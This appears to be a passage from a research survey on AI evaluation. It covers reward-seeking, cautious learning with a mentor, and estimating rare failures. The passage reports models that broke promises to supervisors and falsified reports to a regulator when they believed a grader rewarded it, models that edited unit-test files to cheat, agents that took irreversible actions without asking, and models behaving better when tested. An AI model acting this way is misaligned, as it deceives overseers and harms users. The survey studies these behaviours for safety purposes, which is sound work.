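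*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update, included some tasks that call for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, but their performance on tasks with automatic checks continued to improve exponentially.

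Judging a model's work only as "useful" or "not useful" can hide a lot of progress. In August 2026 a researcher demonstrated this by asking 12 models, released over three years, to reproduce the same experiment. In the experiment, a small network has to identify a handwritten digit after seeing only six pixels. Two players take turns choosing which pixels to reveal, one arguing for the correct digit and the other for a false one. The researcher listed 14 requirements for a correct version and gave each model three attempts.

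The number of requirements met had been rising since GPT-3.5, but almost every attempt failed as a whole until GPT-5, so the ability seemed to appear suddenly. GPT-4o left out difficult parts or got them wrong, while o3 produced code that was mostly right but contained small errors, such as a missing minus sign that made the two opponents cooperate. By GPT-5.6, all three attempts succeeded. The early attempts were so poor that a verifier would have had little to reward, so the task might have looked impossible to check. The same may be true of some tasks that now seem to lack a usable check.

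This is a fair objection to treating METR's result as a sign of no progress. But it concerns one task, and the researcher could list 14 requirements only because the experiment already existed. Nobody can write such a list for a research idea whose value won't be clear for years.

*“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress* (Todd, 2026) gives broader evidence that models are improving at tasks that are harder to check. One benchmark compares models' scores for more than a thousand conceptual arguments with scores from human experts. If the trend since 2023 continues, models will match the experts in the first half of 2028. On a benchmark of realistic legal work, GPT-5.4 completed no tasks in March 2026, while GPT-6.2 completed about 16% in November. Todd argues that tasks vary in how easily they can be checked, and that the usual training methods still work on the harder-to-check ones,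 but more slowly.

The evidence supports Todd on the direction of progress, and AI is improving at more than mathematics and programming. However, most of these measures use an expert's opinion in place of the missing outcome. That is reasonable if the experts are like the neonatal nurses, but a model that perfectly matched experts like Tetlock's political forecasters could still be unreliable.

### Models that learn to please the grader

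Substitute feedback can also teach a model to do whatever earns a high score from its grader, even when its developers or users want something else. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, call this reward-seeking. The grader is the verifier, reward model or other check that scores the model's work.

In training, a reward-seeking model and a model that does what its developers intend can behave identically. Their behaviour differs only when the grader's preferences differ from the developers' intentions. The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, therefore tried to change models' beliefs about the grader's preferences. They trained the models further on thousands of invented memos, articles and other documents that described those preferences as established facts. Stating the preferences in the prompt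 would have been unreliable, because a model might respond as if it were being tested.

They made two copies of each model. For one copy, the documents described a grader that rewarded a certain programming style and users or company leaders who preferred the alternative. For the other copy, they swapped the preferences. The measure was

grader gap = rate of the style when the grader prefers it − rate of the style when the grader prefers the alternative

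The opposing preferences are important. If the documents had described only the grader's taste, a helpful model might have assumed that users shared it.

The researchers applied this to four versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of one reinforcement learning run, before any safety training. The average grader gap across 14 programming tests rose as training went on. Gaps between other pairs, such as users and company leaders, changed comparatively little. The rise was clear in some tests and smaller or uncertain in others.

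Another experiment tested honesty instead of programming style. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, but it could complete its task only by using that tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise. In each case, the documents attributed the opposite preference to OpenAI's leadership.

| Version of o3 | Told that the grader rewards completing the task | Told that the grader rewards honesty |
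|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version looked very honest when it believed the grader valued honesty, even though it had learned that the company's leaders wanted the task done. It had broken the promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any of the documents, so it may already have assumed that graders reward completion. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to a regulator, produced a similar pattern.

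*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026) gives a simpler example that involved no invented documents. A user asked a late version of the model for a random odd number, but stray text in the prompt indicated that a grader rewarded even ones, and the model answered 4.

Verifiers, like reward models, can encourage this behaviour. Redwood Research trained two models on programming tasks using unit tests as the verifier, and both learned to cheat by editing the test files. Højmark and colleagues found that the average grader gap on one programming style was 86 percentage points in one of these models, compared with 33 in the original, and 15 points in the other, compared with 2.

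The evidence for a rise during training comes from a single run and mostly from short programming tasks. The researchers had to adjust their method extensively before it worked reliably, and training on invented documents may have had side effects. Because the o3 versions had no safety training, the figures do not measure how often a released product would behave this way.

Reward-seeking would be particularly troublesome in situations without feedback. A model that has learned to satisfy a grader has no clear target when nobody is grading, and its good behaviour under supervision says little about what it will do then. More varied training examples may not help, though they are the usual remedy for a rule that fits the training data but fails elsewhere, because a reward-seeking model that correctly guesses what the grader wants will also get full marks on the new examples. To distinguish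 it from a model that is trying to do the task as intended, developers need cases where they know the grader is wrong, and these are hardest to find where nobody can check the answer.

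## Why irreversible mistakes defeat trial and error

Developers who discover that a grader has rewarded the wrong behaviour can fix the grader and retrain the model, but some mistakes cannot be reversed. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) contrasts a chatbot's mistakes, which are usually wrong statements that someone can correct, with those of AI agents, which act through tools and may delete a record, submit a form or transfer money. An early irreversible action also limits what the agent can do later to put things right. Trial and error works only if the learner can recover from its errors, and most of the mathematical theory of learning assumes that it can.

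### Regret and the assumption of recovery

Researchers usually measure a learner's losses by its regret:

regret = total reward of a reference policy − total reward of the learner

A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each situation. A learner's regret is how much less it earns on average than a reference policy, which is often the best one available. Suppose one button pays £1 on two thirds of presses and another pays £1 on one third. Each press of the worse button costs the learner about 33p on average, so if it presses that button 30 times in 1,000 rounds, its regret is £10, or 1p a round.

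Good algorithms typically keep total regret to roughly the square root of the number of decisions. With rewards between 0 and 1, total regret is about 100 after 10,000 decisions and 1,000 after a million, so the average regret per decision falls from 0.01 to 0.001. The learner can make any number of mistakes, as long as they become rare enough.

Such guarantees depend on the learner being able to recover. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) describes several ways researchers build in this assumption. Some researchers return the learner to the start after each attempt, as in a computer game, and others assume that it can get from any state to any other. Less obviously, some compare the learner with the best policy available from its present position. By that measure, a robot that has driven off a cliff is doing as well as possible,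 because no policy could do better from the bottom.

Without some such assumption, a guarantee is impossible even with only two actions. Suppose one action gives a reward of 0.5 every round, and the learner has never tried the other. The untried action leads permanently either to a state that gives a reward of 1 every round or to one that gives nothing. The learner may miss out on an extra 0.5 a round if it never tries this action, or lose 0.5 a round for ever if it does. It can't tell which state the action leads to until it tries it, so in one of the two cases its average regret must be at least 0.25 a round, however long it continues. This is a version of what Plaut and colleagues call the "Heaven or Hell" problem.

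Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove a more general result about agents that eventually act optimally in every environment a computer could simulate. Such an agent has to keep trying everything, because an action that looks bad may turn out to be better later. If near-maximal rewards never last for ever, every possible event eventually either happens or becomes permanently inaccessible to the agent. One such event is the agent's own destruction, so the agent ends up either destroyed or "incapacitated", meaning it no longer has any real chance of destroying itself.

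The theorem applies to agents that rule out no possible environment in advance, but real systems usually start with some knowledge. A language model trained on accounts of people who deleted their only copy of a database can learn that this is a bad idea without doing it. Such accounts can replace much of the trial and error for known dangers. They help less in novel situations, where there may be no relevant record.

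### Multiplying the chances of survival

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, propose a different measure. In each round the learner sees a case and either acts or asks a mentor, such as a doctor who supervises a medical AI system. The payoff is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened so far. They define a catastrophe as any irreparable harm, so it could be a serious medical error as well as a large-scale disaster. The learner tries to maximise the product of the payoffs:

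overall chance of avoiding catastrophe = μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T

Here μ₁ is the payoff in round 1, and T is the number of rounds. If each decision carries a 0.1% risk of catastrophe, the chance of getting through 1,000 decisions without one is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. Raising that chance to 99% requires a risk of about 1 in 100,000 per decision. An average regret of 0.001 after a million decisions would usually count as a good result, but if it represented a 0.1% risk of catastrophe per decision, catastrophe would be practically certain.

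Regret in this model is the mentor's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the learner's. Plaut and colleagues want this total, not just its average per round, to approach zero as the number of rounds, T, grows. The total risk cannot fall during a run, but a learner that expects more rounds can adopt stricter standards from the start. They also want the share of rounds in which the learner asks for help to approach zero, so that it becomes self-sufficient.

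The learner never observes the payoffs. A driver who gets home safely does not find out whether the risk was one in ten or one in a million. The learner finds out only what the mentor would do in the cases it asks about, so it needs some way to apply those answers elsewhere. Plaut and colleagues assume that an action the mentor chose in one case is nearly as safe in a similar case:

difference in safety between the mentor's action here and the mentor's action there ≤ L × distance between the two cases

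The constant L limits how quickly the risk can change from one case to another.

Even with this assumption, a learner in the worst case must either keep asking at a constant rate or face near-certain catastrophe. The proof places the cases on a line divided into equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe, and knowing which one doesn't help identify the safe action in any other section.

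Suppose there are 10,000 sections and a million decisions, L is 1, and the learner asks 1,000 questions. It has to guess in at least 9,000 sections, so it makes about 450,000 mistakes. Each mistake carries an average risk of only 1 in 40,000, but the learner's chance of surviving them all is about 1 in 77,000. The mentor would certainly survive. For longer runs, the proof increases the number of sections so that it always exceeds the number of questions.

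### An algorithm that asks for help

Learning becomes possible if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is not too flexible. Either of two conditions is enough, together with the assumption about similar cases. The first is that the class has a finite VC dimension, the measure of flexibility introduced earlier, and the cases are not too concentrated in any small region. The second, which applies even if an adversary chooses the cases one by one, is that the class has a finite Littlestone dimension, which is the number of mistakes the adversary can force on the best learner. Plaut and colleagues prove that under either condition, their algorithm's regret and the rate at which it asks the mentor both approach zero.

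The algorithm keeps a list of candidate policies, each with a weight, and works as follows:

1. On a small, random share of decisions, it asks the mentor and reduces the weight of every candidate that disagrees with the answer.
2. On other decisions, it picks a candidate at random, favouring those with higher weights, and notes the action that candidate recommends.
3. It searches its stored cases for the most similar one in which the mentor chose the same action.
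4. If that case is close enough, it takes the action. Otherwise it asks the mentor, follows the answer and stores the case.

Suppose an X-ray shows a spot 3.1 mm across, and the chosen candidate recommends no biopsy. The mentor has already recommended no biopsy for a similar 3 mm spot. If a difference of 1 mm can change the risk by at most one percentage point, following the candidate adds at most 0.1 points to the risk, even if the mentor would have ordered a biopsy for the new spot.

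The weights limit how many mistakes the learner makes, and the similarity check limits how much harm each mistake can do. If there are at most 50 mistakes and each adds at most 0.001 percentage points of risk, they add at most 0.05 percentage points in total.

In this model, the learner only has to avoid catastrophe, and its performance is compared with the mentor's on the same sequence of cases. The 2025 paper extends the result to environments where an action can change everything that follows, some moves cannot be undone, and nobody resets the learner. The learner must also earn rewards. Regret now compares separate runs by the mentor and the learner from the same starting point, so a learner that falls into a trap the mentor would have avoided keeps losing reward for the rest of the run.

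Plaut and colleagues prove that the learner's average regret and how often it asks for help still approach zero. Their main step is to prove that an algorithm's total lost reward over T decisions is at most T + 1 times its guaranteed limit on added risk in the earlier model. If that limit is 0.01% over a million decisions, the learner loses at most about 100 decisions' worth of reward.

The guarantee is weak when describing a case takes many numbers. With n numbers, the limit on the share of decisions that require a question after T decisions shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/(2n+2)). Ignoring constants, the limit after a million decisions is about 3% when n is 1 but 53% when n is 10, and halving the 53% would take about four million times as many decisions. A photograph takes far more than ten numbers to describe. Plaut and colleagues suggest that starting with existing data could greatly reduce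 the need to ask, but they do not yet consider the algorithm ready for practical use.

### Recognising when to ask

The algorithm also assumes that the learner can measure perfectly how similar two cases are. In practice, it would need a novelty detector, software that flags cases unlike those the system knows. Many detectors check whether a case produces unusual activity inside the system or an unconfident prediction. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that this is not the same as checking whether the case comes from a new distribution, and that such detectors will therefore make errors that no adjustment can remove. The confident mistakes about blond men described earlier illustrate this difference.

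*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether asking for help improved an agent's results in CoinRun, a platform game. The agent trained on levels with a coin at the far right, then played levels with the coin elsewhere. It tended to run past the coin towards the right-hand wall. Letting it consult an expert player whenever it was unsure of its next move improved its results, but it mostly asked after it had reached the wall. Asking at random moments worked better than asking when unsure, and about as well as using a separate anomaly detector.

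The agent had never needed to notice the coin to earn its reward, and Trinh and colleagues concluded that its internal representation of the game probably left the coin out. A detector that relies on that representation cannot flag a coin in the wrong place. A rule for when to ask for help did much better when the researchers trained it on the new levels, but a developer facing a novel situation would not have such levels to train on.

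A detector must also distinguish novel cases from rare but familiar ones. *Is Complex Training Necessary for Long-Tailed OOD Detection?* (2026) gives the example of medical triage, where a system should both recognise rare known conditions and reject unknown ones. Simple methods can confuse the two. *The Hyperspherical Geometry of CLIP Latent Space* (2026) finds that one method, which fits a single bell-shaped distribution to a model's representations of image captions, treats rare concepts as outliers. A learner using such a detector would ask many unnecessary questions about rare cases, and making the detector less sensitive could cause it to miss novel ones.

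Even when a system detects novelty, it must still learn from the labels it requests. Tematelewo (2024), in *Integrated Novelty Detection Systems*, trained a system on daytime photographs of ten kinds of animal in the Serengeti, then showed it new species, behaviours and conditions. The system detected the change in most trials, but it raised one false alarm and completely missed new combinations of behaviours. In the trial with new species, it requested labels for 720 images and then retrained. Its score for identifying animals in images with new species was 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.05 for a version that ignored novelty. Tematelewo attributes the low score to a total failure to recognise new species that were also rare. Today's models may learn much more from a few labels, but the experiment shows that requesting labels for novel cases does not guarantee that a system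 will handle the next case correctly.

Current AI agents know much more about the world than these systems, but they do not always stop in time. In *AgentAbstain*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. The agent should act in one version of each task, but a single change in the other means it should refuse or ask. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled both versions correctly in 59.5% of pairs, while random choices would achieve at most 25%. Some agents, asked to cancel a flight and book a window seat on the next one, cancelled the flight before discovering that no suitable seat existed. A model's ability to stop was only weakly related to its ability to complete tasks. All the models date from May 2026 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

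An agent that judges an action to need permission may still take it without asking. In *DelegationBench*, Pochampally (2026) had ten models judge proposed actions and then carry out similar tasks. Every model asked the user less often when acting than when judging, and for one the rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. The models chose to go ahead 17 to 63 percentage points less often when an action was made irreversible. However, about half of the test pairs on stakes and reversibility also changed something else, so irreversibility may not explain the whole difference.

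### Whether the mentor can help

The theorems compare the learner with its mentor, so a learner that does almost as well as its mentor offers little protection if the mentor would eventually cause a catastrophe. Plaut, Zhu and Russell think that high-stakes applications need a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to avoid an application if no such mentor exists.

In the model, the mentor also answers before anything else happens. A surgical robot may be able to pause while a surgeon considers the problem, but a car travelling at 110 kilometres an hour covers about 150 metres in five seconds. If the mentor needs longer than the situation allows, the system must recognise the danger earlier or have a safe way to stop.

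The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described another difficulty in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), an analysis of people who supervise automated industrial plants. The automation handles routine work, and the operators take over when something goes wrong, which calls for more skill than usual. But skills fade without practice, so an operator who has spent years watching screens may have lost the skill needed to take over. Simulators can provide practice only on faults that someone has foreseen.

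An algorithm that becomes self-sufficient would make this problem worse. Suppose a medical AI system handles 1,000 cases a day and at first refers 10% of them to its supervisor, who makes 100 decisions a day. If the rate falls to 0.1%, the supervisor makes only one, often about an unusual case. The proofs assume that the mentor's policy never changes, so they do not account for supervisors losing skill. Giving supervisors some routine cases would help keep them in practice, but it would use some of the time the system was supposed to save.

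### Making mistakes reversible, and what caution costs

One response is to make more mistakes reversible. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) describes software agents that can return to a saved state after a mistake while keeping notes on what went wrong. This makes trial and error possible again. In one failed case, however, an incorrect diagnosis led the agent to restore the wrong state, and the diagnosis stayed in its notes. Restoring a computer also does not undo an email or payment it has already sent.

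Another response is to check an action before it takes effect. In *Look Before You Leap*, Althoubi (2026) tested an automatic checker on 9,930 computer commands. It caught 95.8% of the invalid ones but also rejected 10% of the valid ones. Its simplest checks caught half of the errors without rejecting any valid command. Such checks require few resources, but they may miss a harmful command, such as one that deletes the wrong file, because it can still be valid.

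Developers can also give agents explicit rules, such as always asking before permanently deleting a file. When Pochampally gave three of the models a written policy that determined the right decision, they followed it with at least 97% accuracy. This suggests that much of the problem arises when nobody has stated the rule, which is likely to include novel situations.

*SIGMA* (2026) quotes guidance that a model should accept a worse expected outcome if this reduces the chance of irreversible harm. The justification is that missed opportunities usually come round again. That is reasonable when deciding whether to delete files, but a patient who needs urgent surgery may not get another chance, so waiting can also be irreversible.

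In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) show how caution could be part of the way an agent learns. The agent's real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but it initially believes that a reward as low as −L is possible. Long experience of good rewards makes it confident in familiar situations, but it cannot rule out disaster in an unprecedented one. If it gives probability q to receiving −L forever, its expected reward is at most 1 − (L + 1)q. It hands control to a mentor when its expected reward falls to −1 or below, so if L is 999, a 0.2% chance of disaster is enough to make it hand over control.

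Ebtekar and Cohen prove that if L is large enough, the agent will not cause any event that a short program can recognise unless one of its mentors has already caused it. The mentor needs to know a safe action but does not have to recognise every dangerous one. The agent also learns to perform about as well as its best mentor almost all the time, while handing over control less and less often. Like Solomonoff induction, the agent cannot be run exactly on any computer, and nobody yet knows how well a practical version would work.

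The agent is cautious about good surprises as well as bad ones, so it may never achieve a harmless and valuable outcome that requires abilities none of its mentors has. A medical agent of this kind, for example, might never try a treatment that its supervising doctors would not have tried themselves. Ebtekar and Cohen suggest using more capable or adventurous mentors, provided that someone can first prove them safe.

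## How to estimate failures too rare to appear in tests

For an agent to have a 99% chance of making 1,000 decisions without a catastrophe, the risk per decision must be about 1 in 100,000 (see the previous section). A developer who tests the agent on 1,000 decisions will probably see no catastrophe, but would probably see none even if the risk were ten times higher. Ordinary testing cannot distinguish these two risks, so developers need to know how much a test without catastrophes proves and what else they can do.

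### What a clean result proves

If a system fails on a fraction p of cases, its chance of passing n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is reasonably compatible with a perfect result, statisticians set this chance at 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If an event never occurs in n trials, the rule of three puts the 95% upper confidence limit on its rate at about 3/n. Hanley and Lippman-Hand published the rule in a medical journal in 1983. If 600 patients take a drug and none has a serious reaction, the rate of serious reactions could still be as high as 3/600, or 1 in 200. If the true rate were any higher, a result this good would happen less than 5% of the time. The limit is not a best guess, since the true rate could be zero.

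Engineers often count reliability in "nines", so that 99% is two nines and 99.9% is three. Each further nine divides the permitted failure rate by ten, so it requires ten times as many tests. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated the exact numbers for safety tests of AI models. The last column of the table shows how easily a system that fails at the stated rate could pass 2,100 tests, the number in the largest of the eight test sets Kaur examined.

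| Reliability | Failure rate | Tests needed, with no failures | Chance of passing 2,100 tests anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1 in 100 | 299 | Almost 0% |
| 99.9% | 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 12% |
| 99.99% | 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 81% |
| 99.999% | 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 98% |

Existing test sets are therefore large enough to rule out common failures but far too small to rule out rare ones. The same arithmetic determines how many miles driverless cars must drive to prove they are safe.

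These numbers also assume that the system passes every test. A single failure raises the upper limit from about 3/n to about 4.7/n, so showing 99.9% reliability would take about 4,700 tests. If the developer fixes the fault, the changed system may have new faults, so strictly speaking the test count starts again from zero.

### Why the real uncertainty is larger

The rule of three requires independent tests, but people who write test prompts often produce many of them from one template. A model that handles one version will probably handle the others, so each additional version provides less evidence than a fresh test would. A standard correction is

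effective number of tests = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the average number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between results within a template. If 520 prompts come from templates with 25 versions each and ρ is 0.1, they are worth about 153 independent tests. The upper limit on the failure rate then rises from about 0.6% to about 2%. Kaur treats this as an approximation, but the direction of the error is clear.

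The tests must also resemble real use. Kaur compared two well-known sets of harmful test prompts with 9,089 queries that real users had sent to chatbots. The test prompts had an average text similarity of 0.18 with each other but only about 0.06 with the real queries. Most of those users were not trying to cause harm, so the test prompts may still resemble real attacks. But whenever tests and real use have different distributions, even a perfect test result places no limit on the failure rate in use without some assumption about how the two distributions are related.

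A clean result is also weak evidence if the test cannot detect the failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thoroughly a trial looked for side effects and how long it followed the patients. A test that ends when an AI agent reports that it has finished will likewise miss damage discovered a month later. Some models may also behave better when they detect that they are being tested.

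### Same average, different reliability

An average success rate does not show whether a system fails on the same tasks each time. Suppose two systems succeed 90% of the time on a set of ten tasks. The steady system always solves nine of them and never solves the tenth. The erratic system has a 90% chance of solving each task on each attempt. The table shows the expected results if each system attempts every task five times.

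| Measure | Steady system | Erratic system |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 90% | 90% |
| Tasks solved at least once in five runs | 90% | Over 99.9% |
| Tasks solved on all five runs | 90% | 59% |

Researchers call the second measure pass@5 and the third pass^5. The erratic system is more useful when someone can check its work and ask it to try again, but the steady one is better for unattended work if its users know which task not to give it.

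Repeating tests is not a substitute for testing a wider range of tasks. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, separate the two sources of uncertainty:

variance of the average score = (variance between tasks + run-to-run variance / runs per task) / number of tasks

If a developer tests the steady system on 100 randomly chosen tasks, its average score has a standard error of 3 percentage points, whether it attempts each task once or a thousand times. Running the erratic system five times per task would reduce its standard error from 3 points to 1.3. Milletarì and Kundu also warn that repeating attempts cannot correct an unrepresentative mix of tasks.

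None of these measures accounts for how much harm the failures do. If each system handles 1,000 tasks a day, each will fail about 100 times. The steady system's failures might all be harmless error messages, while about one of the erratic system's failures each day deletes a customer's records, even though both systems have the same average score.

### Measuring the reliability of AI agents

In February 2026, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University proposed measuring these properties separately. Their paper, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, draws on safety practice in fields such as aviation and nuclear power to define twelve measures in four dimensions. The latest version covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026.

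| Dimension | What it covers | How the researchers tested it | Change in newer models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether results, steps and costs are similar each time | Five runs of each task | Little improvement |
| Robustness | Whether small changes cause failures | Reworded instructions, reformatted data and simulated tool faults | Most models coped well with faults and new formats, but rewording still caused failures |
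| Predictability | Whether the agent's confidence matches its success | Asking the agent to rate its confidence after each task | Confidence closer to the true success rate, but mixed results on telling successes from failures |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks rules, and how seriously | A language model checking records of each run | Fewer violations |

The agents attempted 165 tasks from GAIA, a test of web research and file handling, and 26 from τ-bench, in which they act as airline customer service staff. The researchers left out the other 24 airline tasks because those tasks contained errors. An overall reliability score, the average of the first three dimensions, rose only slightly over 24 months of model releases, even though the newer models were much more accurate. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA.

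This result is easy to misread because the researchers designed their measures to be independent of accuracy. Their formula for the consistency of results is

consistency = average over tasks of (2p − 1)²

where p is the share of runs in which the agent solves a task. Over many runs, the steady system would score 1 and the erratic one 0.64. But a system that solved every task only 10% of the time would also score 0.64, so an improvement from 10% to 90% would not show up at all. The small rise in reliability does not mean that agents fail as often as they did two years earlier. It means that their greater accuracy has not made them much steadier or more predictable overall.

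Rabanser and colleagues point out that current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks. They accept that the problem could in principle disappear as models improve, because an agent that never fails is also perfectly consistent. They kept safety out of the overall score because an average could hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1%. The study used only two benchmarks, with one software setup for each, so the trend it found may not hold elsewhere.

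Newer measurements show that the best models have become very consistent on some kinds of task. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models in November on 544 elementary questions, grouped into sets of four close variants. One question asks how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The table compares a model's accuracy on one attempt with its chance of answering all four variants correctly four times each. The last column shows what that chance would be if the model were equally likely to fail on every attempt at every question.

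| Model | One attempt | All 16 attempts | All 16, if failures were spread evenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 70% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 49% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 23% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% | 0.2% |

The gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 grows from 6.6 points on one attempt to 29.4 points over 16 attempts. All the models did better than the figures in the last column, which means that their failures were concentrated on particular questions. Astra in particular resembles the steady system, because it got nearly all its failed questions wrong on every attempt. About 73% of the models' wrong answers came from misreading an image.

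The scores probably understate reliability on everyday simple questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had failed. People also make mistakes on these selected questions, and individuals who answered one from each group got 90.8% right.

*APIFlow-Bench* (2026) found a similar pattern in 467 tasks that require a long series of dependent requests to other software. Each of the 19 models solved 85% to 92% of the tasks at least once in five attempts, but the share solved every time ranged from 42% to 86%. Requiring success on all five attempts lowered the leading models' success rates by only 2 to 4 percentage points, but lowered the rate of the small model GPT-5.4-mini by 26.

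Models can be much less consistent on harder tasks. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), an agent using Anthropic's Sonnet model attempted 87 tasks five times each and passed about 19% of its runs. It passed 24 tasks at least once but only 12 every time. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 100 programming tasks selected for their difficulty. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest average score, 67% including partial credit, but on 80 of the tasks no model earned full marks on all five runs. Consistency therefore seems to depend partly on how close a task is to the limit of a model's ability, and a good record on easy tasks is weak evidence of consistency on harder ones.

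Agents can also underestimate how often they succeed. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), agents succeeded on 93% of runs but reported an average confidence of 32%. A user who relied on the reported confidence would check a lot of correct work.

### Forecasting failures that have not happened yet

Repeated runs can reveal failures that happen a few times in a hundred, but a widely used model answers billions of queries. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a way to estimate much rarer failures from a small test. A safe answer to a test query still leaves open how close the model came to giving a harmful one. Their method measures this closeness and extrapolates from the riskiest queries:

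1. Collect a sample of queries, such as 1,000, from the same distribution as the queries expected in use.
2. For each query, estimate the probability p that the model's answer will show the unwanted behaviour. If the behaviour is one specific sentence, the researchers can calculate p from the probabilities the model gives to each word. Otherwise, they generate many answers and count.
3. Convert each probability to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
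4. Take the ten highest scores. For each, estimate the fraction of queries that score at least as high, and fit a straight line: ln(fraction) = aψ + b.
5. To forecast the riskiest of n queries, set the fraction to 1/n. The line gives ψ = −(ln n + b)/a, which converts back to a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. The upper tail of many distributions approaches one of a few standard shapes. For one of these, the Gumbel distribution, the logarithm in step 4 falls in a nearly straight line.

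Suppose that one query in 100 has at least a 10⁻⁶ probability of producing the behaviour, and one in 1,000 has at least a 10⁻⁴ probability. The size of the exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. On a straight line, it falls by another third with each tenfold increase in queries, to about 2.7 at 10,000 and 1.8 at 100,000. The riskiest of 100,000 queries would then produce the behaviour about once in 60 attempts. A developer who had asked each of the 1,000 test queries once would almost certainly not have seen the behaviour.

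Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models with requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, and the share rose to 86% when they used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some of the misses must have been very large.

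A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. Its forecasts were too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the method based on the highest scores. A forecast that is too low could lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

Step 2 can require sampling a very large number of answers when the probabilities are tiny. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduced that number with importance sampling. They altered a model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, then weighted each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. An answer that the altered model is 1,000 times as likely to give as the original therefore counts as a thousandth of an answer. The estimates matched those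 from ordinary sampling but needed only a tenth to a twentieth as many answers.

Testing only one answer per request can miss harmful behavior. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when the researchers took only its most likely answer. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests. Rewording a request could also change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so a low probability for one wording is weak evidence about another.

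### When the forecast fails

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) states two assumptions on which the method of Jones and colleagues depends. The highest scores must continue along the line at the scale of real use, and the test sample must include the kinds of query that will turn out to be riskiest. Schwarzer and Niekum tested the method on toxic prompts from real users, forecasting the probability that a model's response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast for the riskiest prompt was too low for all eleven models.

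A rare kind of query can cause this even when the test sample comes from exactly the right distribution. If a dangerous kind makes up 1 in 10,000 queries, a sample of 1,000 has about a 90% chance of missing it, while a million queries in deployment will include about 100. If the sample misses it, the fitted line describes only the other kinds. This is the missing mass again, but here the unseen kinds may be the most harmful.

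Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead of the forecasting method. They repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small test sample and a larger set that stands in for real use, then train the model so that forecasts based on the sample become more accurate. On the toxic prompts, this training reduced the forecasts' squared error by a factor of 3.2 and barely changed the model's other behaviour. They trained only models with up to 8 billion parameters, and a developer still needs a training set large enough to contain the rare kinds of prompt.

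### Searching for failures deliberately

Developers also look for failures directly, a practice called red teaming. Experts or automated programs try to provoke a harmful response, using what they learn from each attempt to guide the next. Within an afternoon, a good search can find a failure that random testing would take millions of queries to reach, and a single success shows that the failure is possible.

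However, finding a failure through search does not show how often it will happen. Jones and colleagues point out that a search may find a failure too rare to occur in practice, or miss a common one by looking in the wrong place. Forecasts can also guide the search. When the researchers used them to choose which of two models should generate attacks, they picked the better one 63% of the time, and 79% of the time when the difference was large.

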